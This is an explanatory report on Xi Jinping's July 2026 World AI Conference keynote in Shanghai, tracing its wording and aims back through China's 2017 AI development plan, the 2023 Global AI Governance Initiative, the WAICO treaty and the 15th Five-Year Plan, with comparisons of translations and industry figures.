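# Xi Jinping's July 2026 World AI Conference speech and China's earlier AI governance initiatives

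## What Xi said in Shanghai in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and head of the ruling Communist Party, opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai with a speech on global AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions countries might use to manage artificial intelligence together. The day before, 29 countries had signed a treaty in Shanghai creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in 2025. A good deal of the speech was familiar from the AI plans and proposals China's government had been publishing since 2017.

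Chinese institutions tend to describe the whole series as one continuous effort, and so did António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, at the opening ceremony. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi had announced in 2023. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), an article from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the 2023 principles as the foundation and an action plan of July 2025 as the step that put them into practice.

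Outside specialists were more divided about what was new in the speech. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short comments gathered by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies singled out Xi's reference to "loss of control" over AI as new. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw his support for open-source AI as a reiteration. Both could easily be right, since they were discussing different sentences.

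### WAIC and its speakers

WAIC, held every year since 2018, is part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. The ninth edition, from 17 to 20 July 2026, drew more than 400,000 visitors and 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). A High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance runs alongside the exhibition. Around 80 countries and international organisations took part in that meeting, compared with "more than 100" in the event as a whole, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026).

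The World AI Conference (WAIC) grew out of domestic industrial policy. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces it to the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in July 2017. Shanghai's city government issued its own document to implement the plan that October. The city's action plan for 2019 to 2021 listed WAIC among the platforms that would gather innovation resources from around the world.

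Xi took part in the first conference by letter. Li Qiang, then the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, read it aloud, and Vice Premier Liu He gave a speech, according to *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) from the city's economy and information technology commission (SHEITC). Xi wrote that AI raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government, and that countries needed to explore them together.

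Li was still speaking at WAIC as Shanghai's party chief in 2021, according to SHEITC's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021). He became premier in 2023 and spoke at the conference in that role in 2024, according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's head of government therefore opened the conference two years before Xi did. Li opened it again in July 2025, when he proposed the organisation that became WAICO.

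Xi appeared at WAIC for the first time in 2026. Ten months earlier, he had only sent a letter to another Chinese AI fair (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025*, 2025).

The foreign guests changed over the same years. In 2019 Elon Musk debated Alibaba founder Jack Ma on the WAIC stage. Later speakers included Henry Kissinger, AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Thome notes that none of these Western technologists and former officials came in 2026. The speakers who followed Xi were Guterres, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia and Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand.

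### Kinds of document

The texts that lie behind the keynote differ a good deal in who wrote them, for whom, and whether anybody has to obey them.

| Date | Document | Author | Addressee | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 plan) | State Council | Chinese ministries and local governments | Directs officials inside China |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 initiative) | China, announced by Xi | All governments | None |
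| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly, on China's proposal | UN member states | A recommendation |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All (the 2024 capacity-building plan) | China | Mainly developing countries | China's own political promise |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 action plan) | WAIC, with China as host | Governments, companies, researchers | None |
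| 16 July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | The signatory states | The same states | Binds its parties once in force |
| 17 July 2026 | The keynote | Xi | Foreign guests and Chinese officials | None in law |
| 17 July 2026 | Chair's Statement, in 15 points | China as host | Participants and the wider public | None |

("Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need, here to use and govern AI.)

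A State Council plan is an instruction to lower levels of the Chinese government. It sets targets, and they write their own documents to meet them, as Shanghai did within months in 2017. Courts do not apply the plan as they would a statute, and it has no force outside China. An initiative (*changyi* in Chinese) is a proposal to other governments, which may welcome or ignore it but do not sign it.

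"Action plan" refers to two different things in this series. The 2024 capacity-building plan lists what China offers to do, while the 2025 action plan lists what everyone ought to do. The version of the 2025 plan published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the conference, not the Chinese government, as the body that released it.

A chair's statement is the host's own summary of a meeting. Hosts use the form when they want a text on record without negotiating every line with every delegation. The form is also common outside China. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) describe their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, from a UN-organised meeting in Geneva, as a summary by the co-chairs. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that China released the Shanghai statement "as the host" after consulting widely and summing up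 participants' views, and that the statement contained broad international consensus. That consensus is China's judgement, and no list of endorsing countries accompanies the text.

Point 7 of the statement, in the version the Shanghai news site Jiemian published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI to always remain under human control. Xi's second observation has the same items in the same order, which gives some indication of where the wording came from.

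Unlike a treaty, the keynote creates no obligations under international law, but it is more than ceremony. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, wrote in DigiChina's collection that leaders' speeches at WAIC carry policy guidance that companies interpret and may gain from following.

### The keynote from beginning to end

The official English translation of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) is looser than the Chinese text in a few important places.

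Xi began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where a group of young scholars introduced the idea of artificial intelligence. This was the only time he named the United States. After a line each on the steam engine, electricity and the internet, he asked four questions, translated literally here for clarity. When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them? When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be assured? When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up? When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit? Security, ethics and employment were all in the 2018 letter. Xi did not mention employment in 2026, but it appears in point 6 of the Chair's Statement.

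He then gave China's general position: countries should put people at the centre and develop AI "for the positive and for good", so that it serves shared prosperity and common security. Four "observations" followed. (The Chinese word, *yijian*, can also mean suggestions, which is nearer to what they are.)

Xi put openness first. He described AI as moving "from the digital world into the physical world" and urged countries to encourage open source and sharing. Most of that paragraph of the speech, though, uses the language of Chinese economic planning and gives a foreign audience the same advice that Chinese provincial officials hear regularly: upgrade traditional industries, grow emerging ones, and prepare for future ones.

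In his second observation, on security, Xi asked governments to take seriously both "inherent and secondary risks", meaning risks that arise within the technology and risks that follow from it. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to stay under human control. In the same paragraph he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but he was probably referring to the United States, which restricts the sale of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. It is a little surprising that he made this complaint under security, since it fits more obviously under his observation on openness.

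Xi's third topic was civilisations. He said that AI should not erode the diversity of the world's cultures and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI systems. Xi has used that phrase regularly in his diplomacy since 2015, and Chinese officials prefer it to "universal values", which they associate with the West. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought the offer would appeal to countries with no leading AI laboratory of their own, but doubted that China would honour it where its political interests were at stake. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on local data and traditional Chinese characters, for example.

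In his fourth observation, on global governance, Xi backed the role of the UN, called for help to the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific, as a political group) and warned against "new historical injustice in AI". He also asked countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, so as to arrive early at a framework with broad consensus. Very little of that last request was new. At WAIC in 2024, Li Qiang had called for coordination on the same three things and for a framework with broad consensus, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Li added the word "early" in his speech the following year, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

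The foreign ministry labelled Xi's four observations development, security, civilisations and governance. These are the subjects, in order, of four general foreign-policy programmes that Xi launched between 2021 and 2025: the Global Development, Global Security, Global Civilization and Global Governance Initiatives. Xi did not mention the programmes in the keynote, but the match looks deliberate. On the day of the speech, the ministry also described WAICO as a way of carrying out the Global Governance Initiative, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). If the match is deliberate, the four-part structure is newer than the 2023 initiative, though some of the speech's content is not.

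Xi then turned to China, which is in the first year of its 15th Five-Year Plan, and credited its progress to a combination of markets and active government. He mentioned AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through every sector of the economy, and put the core industries of the "smart economy" at more than a trillion yuan. Xinhua gave a figure of 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) for core AI industries in 2025. The English and Chinese versions of the speech differ on safety. In the English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese uses an older and more balanced formula, that China gives equal weight to development and security. Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which fits the Chinese version better.

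Xi then listed the "international public goods" he said China had provided, starting with the 2023 initiative and continuing with the UN resolution, the 2024 capacity-building plan, an AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative and the proposal for WAICO. He left out the 2017 plan and the 2025 action plan. The 2017 plan didn't fit the list because its goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The omission of the 2025 action plan is harder to explain, since it came out at the same conference as the WAICO proposal. Perhaps Xi left it out because it was formally the conference's document and not China's. His list makes Chinese AI policy look more outward-facing from the start than it was.

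Xi devoted a paragraph of the speech to WAICO. He said that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo, and that WAICO, only an idea a year earlier, had become a reality that answered "the call of the Global South". He then made three pledges to developing countries for the next five years: 5,000 training places, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

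In the official English, the speech's closing lines list separate duties, among them to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese ties these duties to the pace of AI: the faster it advances, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve the measures against loss of control. According to Arcesati, this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. The ministry's own summary of the speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits the mention and goes straight from the pledges to China's readiness to work with all parties. The reason is unclear, but it may simply be space, since the summary also omits the list of earlier initiatives.

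In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), Paul Triolo summarized the speech as having two themes, spreading the benefits of AI and keeping it safe. This fairly reflects the speech's emphasis but leaves out its passages on culture and national security. Xi did not mention military AI, which a head of state might be expected to discuss.

### How to tell continuity from change

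Five features of the speech are worth comparing with each earlier document: its goals, its wording, its legal form, the money and people it commits, and who is speaking to whom. A speech can be new in some of these respects and not in others.

Goals are the most basic of these and the hardest to infer from the texts. The 2017 plan sets a national goal with a date, while the keynote is about sharing AI with others. China might have replaced the first aim with the second, or it might hold both and mention whichever suits the audience, so silence about an old goal is weak evidence that China has dropped it.

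Wording is easier to check, but Chinese official texts reuse set phrases heavily, so a repeated phrase is uninformative and an added or altered one is more interesting. Comparisons also need to use the Chinese versions wherever possible, because translation can introduce differences. The English version of the keynote has "safe, secure and controllable" AI, while the summary of Li's 2024 speech has "safe, reliable, and controllable". This difference almost certainly comes from the translator rather than a change of policy, because the middle term in Xi's Chinese is the ordinary word for "reliable". One word can also cover several ideas. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

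She also cautions that a phrase may seem new in the keynote only because Xi had not previously used it in public. Before 2026, his fullest remarks on AI came in study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries of them.

A proposal, a UN recommendation and a treaty create different legal obligations even when their wording is identical. The WAICO agreement is the only treaty in the series.

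In the keynote, Xi specified 5,000 places, 30 countries and a five-year timeframe, but gave no budget.

China's message had earlier come in a letter and then from a premier, and this time the president delivered it in person. *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (Ma, Feng and Liu, 2026) interpreted Xi's attendance as a signal that AI had become a cornerstone of China's geopolitical strategy. That may be right, but Shanghai was also hosting three foreign leaders, the UN secretary-general and the signing of a treaty that China had sponsored, and Xi might well have come for those whatever he thought about AI. His presence probably matters more for its effect inside China, where officials and companies take their cues from the speaker's rank, than as evidence that the policy had changed.

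## The 2017 plan and the goal of leading AI innovation by 2030

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which China's State Council issued in 2017, is the oldest and least diplomatic text in the series. It called AI a new focus of international competition and told officials to build a first-mover advantage for China. The plan said China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. It also acknowledged that the country had few major original results and trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

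### Three steps to 2030

The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. For each year, it combines technical aims with two targets in yuan, one for the "core" AI industry and a much larger one for related industries.

| By | Technical aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with advanced countries; make important progress in theory and core technology | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
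| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

These targets are for industry size, not public spending, and the plan has no overall budget. They imply growth of a little over 20% a year for the core industry throughout the 2020s.

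The plan's technical aims now look somewhat dated. Its favoured fields include "swarm intelligence", which here mostly means large numbers of people and machines solving problems together online, and "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines human and machine judgement. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, do not appear in the plan. The closest technology, natural language processing, comes last in a list of eight key technologies.

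The plan's best-known goal is for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in DigiChina's English translation. Press reports often inflate this into a plan to dominate AI. The State Council's Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is vaguer. The adjective *zhuyao* can mean "main" or just "major", and Chinese has no articles to show whether there is one such centre or several. Elsewhere, the document uses *shijie zhuyao* ("the world's major") to describe developed countries, of which there are more than one. "A major world centre of AI innovation" is therefore a defensible and much more modest translation. The English version also omits a qualifier, since the goal in Chinese is to reach a world-leading level "overall".

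The plan as a whole is still very ambitious. It calls for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology by 2030 and includes a section on moving AI between civilian and military use. China clearly wanted to be at the top, but it is less clear that it expected to be there alone.

### Law, standards and international rules

The plan also sets a legal target for each of its three steps. China was to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial system of AI law and the ability to assess and control security risks by 2025, and a fuller legal system by 2030. The plan calls for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, and a code of conduct for AI product designers. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.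 The plan also asks for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", and Xi used the same three Chinese adjectives nine years later.

The plan's international passages are short and scattered. One sentence commits China to taking an active part in global AI governance and to studying shared problems, including safety supervision and "robot alienation". (The Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, is also the Marxist term for people's creations coming to stand against them.) Most of the rest is commercial. The plan calls for Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards, so that Chinese standards help to sell Chinese products abroad. It also calls for officials to speed up the use of AI in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

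The plan also directs officials to promote "the establishment of international AI organizations" and to draw up international standards jointly. Li Qiang proposed such an organisation, WAICO, eight years later, but the 2017 line probably shows little more than that the drafters thought international bodies would be useful to Chinese industry. It appears in a passage on resources, just after advice about foreign mergers and overseas research centres, and a body that writes standards could as easily be an industry association as a treaty organisation.

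The subjects of China's later AI diplomacy date from the 2017 plan, but the justification has changed more than the subjects have. In the plan, international cooperation was mainly a way to strengthen China's own AI sector, whereas Xi's 2026 keynote presented it as something China provides for others.

### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The plan's closest domestic successor is AI Plus. The State Council completed the policy's main document, *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), on 21 August 2025 and released it five days later. ("Opinions" of this kind are instructions to ministries and local governments.) The document covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach adoption rates of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.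 It also calls for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

An adoption rate is a very different kind of target from becoming one of the world's innovation centres. It is also hard to check, because it is unclear whether the headline percentage refers to people, companies or machines. One official figure gives a rough idea of how much adoption is still needed. By the end of 2025, over 30% of Chinese manufacturers with an annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to industry minister Li Lecheng in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

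The 2017 plan also covered applications, with separate paragraphs on farms, courts, hospitals and schools. AI Plus later gave those applications higher priority.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continued the shift. The government submitted a draft to the national legislature on 5 March 2026. It is the first five-year plan since the current AI boom began and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, a point that DigiChina asked contributors to its forum on the plan to consider. Both events influenced the final outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*. Its three chapters on digital technology and AI cover, in order, the supply of computing power, algorithms and data; the spread of AI through the economy; and regulation. Officials are to study the case for very large computing clusters, build hardware and software that China controls,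 and help smaller companies afford computing power.

The draft still supported frontier research, encouraging work on AI agents and robots and calling for researchers to explore paths to artificial general intelligence, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Before the plan's adoption, Arcesati summed up the approach in *China's next five-year bet on AI* as self-reliance, diffusion "and a lot of hype", and warned that embracing AI so completely did not guarantee success.

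The keynote takes more of its wording from the five-year plan than from the 2017 plan. The planning language in Xi's first observation follows the order of the five-year plan's chapters on industry. He also paired an efficient market with an active government, which is one of that plan's guiding principles. When he described China's own regulation, he listed laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical principles, and the five-year plan lists the same items in the same order.

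### Comparing the trillion-yuan figures

The 2017 plan set a 2030 target of over a trillion yuan for the core AI industry. Xi said in Chinese that the core industries of the smart economy had "already exceeded" a trillion yuan. Because the two figures cover different categories, Xi's doesn't prove that China has reached the target early.

Several Chinese bodies publish figures under similar names. The industry ministry and one of its research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), measure the core AI industry. Another institute under the ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), measures "core industries for smart economy", according to Ma (2026) in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China publishes a separate figure for the wider digital economy in *Value Added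 of China’s Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025).

| Category | Source of the figure | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry, target for 2030 | 2017 plan | Over 1 trillion |
| Core AI industry, 2025 | Industry ministry | Over 1.2 trillion |
| Core industries of the smart economy, no year given | The keynote | Over 1 trillion |
| Core industries of the smart economy, 2025 | CCID | 4.77 trillion |
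| Core industries of the digital economy, 2024 | National Bureau of Statistics of China | 14.09 trillion (value added) |

The 2017 plan defines the "smart economy" more broadly than the AI industry, as an economy in which AI has merged with every other sector. In *Smart economy gateway to immense potential* (Ma, 2026), Huang Qunhui, a former head of the economics institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defines it similarly, as existing industries that use AI plus new kinds of business built on it. CCID's total is about four times the ministry's, as expected for a broader category.

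Xi was probably using the narrower number, since "more than one trillion" fits 1.2 trillion yuan but would greatly understate 4.77 trillion. The labels are used loosely, however. The same total appears as the "AI core industry" in the headline of the article on CCID's report and as the core industries of the smart economy in the article's text.

The ministry's figures are a better test than Xi's sentence because they at least use the plan's term, "core AI industry". CAICT put the core AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). That was already more than twice the plan's target for 2025. The 2025 figure, over 1.2 trillion yuan, also passed the 2030 target.

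This is a real achievement, but it is hard to interpret. The plan never defines the core AI industry, so CAICT may be counting things the plan's drafters did not have in mind. Applications made up 55% of CAICT's total for 2025, according to China Daily (2026), and chips, computing and other foundations another 38%, which leaves about 7% for models and frameworks. More than half of the total therefore depends on a judgement about what counts as an AI application rather than ordinary software. The broader target looks harder to meet. China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*, a video explainer, says AI-related industries are expected to exceed 10 trillion yuan under the new plan, the same figure the State Council set in 2017 for 2030.

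China could exceed all of the plan's yuan targets for the size of its AI industry and still be second in the technology.

### China's position in late 2026

China's AI models are close behind America's. The strongest publicly available systems at the end of 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, and they trail the American leaders by some months. Thome traces the rise of Chinese models from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out the day before Xi spoke. Li Lecheng said in March that China had ranked first in the world for downloads of open-source models over the previous year. This ranking is good evidence that people use Chinese models but weaker evidence of their quality, because the leading American companies mostly sell access to their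 best models and do not offer them for download.

Chips are a harder problem. The 2017 plan named high-end chips as a weakness, and nine years later the five-year plan put integrated circuits first among the fields that need "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs", which suggests the weakness remains. Chinese factories made 279.8 billion integrated circuits in the first half of 2026, 23.1% more than a year earlier, according to Sun (2026) in a newspaper run by the statistics bureau. But that total includes all chips, even cheap ones for cars and household appliances, so it is a poor measure of progress on the processors that train AI models.

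The gap in computing power is the widest of the three. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). These figures leave out smaller machines, which matter for running AI services, but they are a reasonable guide to who can train the largest models.

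Whether China is on course for 2030 therefore depends a lot on whether one translates *zhuyao* as "major" or "primary". China is already a major world centre of AI innovation, and on the panel's figures all countries other than the United States and China share the remaining 10% of that computing power. To become the primary centre, China would have to overtake the United States in four years, starting with a fifth of the American computing power. That seems unlikely unless Chinese developers find ways to work with much less computing power.

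### Why the keynote leaves the goal out

Xi did not restate the goal in his keynote. Neither the Chinese nor the English text mentions an innovation centre, the year 2030 or China's rank in the world. One passage near the beginning faintly echoes the 2017 plan. It describes intelligent technologies in terms of human-machine collaboration, cross-sector integration, and joint creation and sharing, which are three of the four phrases the plan uses to define the smart economy. His speechwriters evidently picked up the vocabulary, perhaps from later documents that borrowed it.

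The simplest explanation is that China's ambition is unchanged and Xi left it out of the speech out of tact. He was telling foreign leaders that AI should not be one country's solo, so it would have been awkward to add that China means to be the world's main centre of it. The government still uses competitive language when it addresses its own officials. The five-year plan calls for China to win the strategic initiative amid fierce international competition, to seize the commanding heights of science and technology, and to lead in more fields. It lists AI first among the strategic technologies to which this applies.

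Alternatively, China's leaders may now care more about spreading AI than about being first to invent it. The domestic documents are better evidence for this than the keynote because they weren't written to reassure foreigners. The 2026 five-year plan would have been a natural place to repeat the 2017 goal, since both end in 2030, but its AI chapters do not. In 2017, China was to occupy the commanding heights of AI science and technology, while the new plan's AI Plus chapter refers to those of AI's *application in industry*. The State Council's AI target for 2030 is now an adoption rate.

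Both explanations are probably right, but they explain different things. Tact is enough to explain the keynote, and nothing in the speech suggests that China has given up on leading. But the shift towards adoption is visible in instructions to Chinese officials, which tact can't explain. Thome thinks Beijing now sees technological strength and the spread of AI as things that must go together, and this fits the documents better than the idea that one has replaced the other. Promoting adoption also suits China. Adoption depends less on the most advanced chips than frontier research does, and China's enormous manufacturing sector gives it a better chance of leading there.

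## The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum marking ten years of the Belt and Road. His speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), has two sentences on the initiative, in the fifth of its eight "steps", after a promise of more joint laboratories. Most of the other steps concern Belt and Road business such as transport, trade and loans.

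The initiative suited its audience because much of it concerns what developing countries can expect from the countries that lead in AI. More than 150 countries, most of them developing, had signed Belt and Road documents by then.

On 23 October, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, sent the full text to the secretary-general and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023). Any member state can do this, so the letter is not evidence that anyone else supported the initiative. At a meeting of China's cybersecurity standards committee in early November, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, proposed using the initiative as a guide for writing technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

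### The earlier texts on data, weapons and ethics

Much of the initiative's wording had been used before. In September 2020 Wang Yi, the foreign minister, had proposed international rules on data, which many observers saw as a response to the Clean Network, a Trump administration programme to keep Chinese technology out of the world's internet infrastructure. DigiChina's *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022) describes how Xi presented the proposal differently to different audiences. He stressed security to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members are mostly autocracies, and also brought up the digital economy with the BRICS and G20 countries.

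The *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eight points. One is that states should respect each other's "sovereignty, jurisdiction and governance of data" and should not obtain data located in another state through companies or individuals without that state's permission. Another is that governments should encourage companies to obey the law wherever they operate.

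China then submitted two papers on AI to meetings on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms-control treaty. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, said the first, submitted in December 2021, was the country's first proposal for regulating military AI (quoted in Xinhua, 2021). The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks major countries to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It opposes using "advantages in AI technology" to undermine other countries' sovereignty. It also contains the complaint about overstretching national security that Xi made in the keynote. The 2023 initiative does not include that phrase.

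The second paper, the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (November 2022), calls on governments to build ethical systems that fit their own stage of development and their "social and cultural characteristics". By October 2023, China had applied language from a weapons conference to AI in general and presented it at a development forum.

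### The eleven points in order

The initiative has a short preamble and eleven unnumbered points. The right-hand column below gives the earlier Chinese text whose wording or ideas come closest.

| Point | What it asks of states | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put people at the centre, protect public safety, and use AI on problems such as climate change | 2022 |
| 2 | Respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws when supplying AI; do not use AI to interfere in their affairs | 2020 and 2021 |
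| 3 | Keep AI in line with international law and "humanity's common values"; fight misuse by terrorists and criminals; be prudent with military AI | 2021 |
| 4 | Accept that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI; share knowledge; avoid exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | 2021 and 2022 |
| 5 | Test and manage AI by level of risk, and see that developers keep it under human control | 2021 and 2022 |
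| 6 | Improve laws on privacy and data security | 2020 and 2022 |
| 7 | Avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | 2022 |
| 8 | Write ethical rules, set up ethics reviews, and make clear who is responsible for what | 2022, almost word for word |
| 9 | Seek consensus, move gradually, and respect differences between countries' policies | 2021 and 2022 |
| 10 | Develop technology for governing AI, and use AI against AI's own risks | None |
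| 11 | Give developing countries more say and more help; discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework | 2021, for the help |

None of the points has a deadline, and the initiative assigns nobody to check whether states follow them. Points 5 to 8 are fairly ordinary regulatory advice that could appear in a European document. The dispute is mainly over points 2, 4 and 11, which deal with relations between states.

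On the day of the announcement, the foreign ministry grouped the initiative's contents under development, security and governance. Its short list of "core components", in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), includes equality between countries and help for developing ones but leaves out sovereignty. The omission is surprising because sovereignty is the second of the initiative's eleven principles. Perhaps the ministry thought equality would appeal more to foreign audiences, or perhaps it was only shortening the list.

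### Respect for sovereignty

The sovereignty principle in the English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) asks anyone who supplies AI to other countries to respect their sovereignty and "strictly" follow their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' internal affairs or their "social systems and social order", or endanger their sovereignty.

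The Chinese text, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is stricter on suppliers than the English because it adds that they should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction. For example, a Chinese company that sells a medical AI system in Kenya should follow Kenyan law under either version, but under the Chinese version it should also answer under that law if the system misdiagnoses patients. The Chinese text also objects to using *advantages* in AI technology against other countries, as the 2021 military paper did. The English leaves that word out, so the second sentence is more plainly aimed at whichever country leads in AI when read in Chinese.

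This principle is for countries that buy AI, and it would apply to Chinese suppliers as much as American ones. A government that wanted to regulate Chinese chatbots could cite it to Beijing.

The initiative offers people much less protection from their own governments. Its sentence about manipulating opinion is in a passage about what countries do to one another, and nothing in it clearly covers a state that uses AI on its own public. The initiative refers to the "rights and interests of humanity" and to "various groups", but "human rights" does not appear in either the Chinese or the English text.

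### Equal rights for developing countries

Equality appears twice in the initiative, in somewhat different senses. Under point 4, all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have equal rights to develop and use AI. This is mostly a right to freedom from interference, since the rest of the point lists ways other countries should not obstruct that development and use. The words "social system" extend the right to one-party states, including China.

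Point 11 goes further, calling for equal rights, opportunities and rules in AI development and governance, more representation and a stronger voice for developing countries, and assistance to close the gap. It does not say who should provide the assistance, whereas the 2021 paper said that "developed countries should assist developing countries". China calls itself a developing country, so the older wording put the duty on others. Dropping it may have been stylistic, but it also left room for China to present itself as a provider, as Xi did at length in the keynote.

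Two weeks later, China repeated the equality principle at a summit in Britain. On 1 November 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), a statement on the risks of the most capable AI systems. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries "regardless of their size and scale" had equal rights to develop and use AI, according to an official translation quoted by Reuters. His statement nearly repeats point 4 but leaves out its reference to social systems.

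The declaration doesn't use the terms "sovereignty" or "equal rights", but it does mention human rights and fundamental freedoms. China was evidently willing to accept that wording in a non-binding statement. Other parts were easier to accept, since the declaration twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which is close to the initiative's respect for differences between countries' policies.

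### What Xi changed in 2026

The keynote contains neither the word "sovereignty" nor the equal-rights formula. The closest passages are the one on the diversity of civilisations and the warning about "historical injustice", but neither simply restates the earlier principle.

The 2023 initiative mentions civilisation only as something all humanity shares. Its point on discrimination covers ethnicity and belief, but it does not mention languages or whether AI might erode a culture. The 2022 ethics paper had already mentioned each country's culture as a reason for governments to write their own rules, and the foreign ministry had tied the 2023 initiative to Xi's Global Civilization Initiative. But civilisation was not one of the ministry's three headings for AI in 2023, and only became one of Xi's four observations in 2026.

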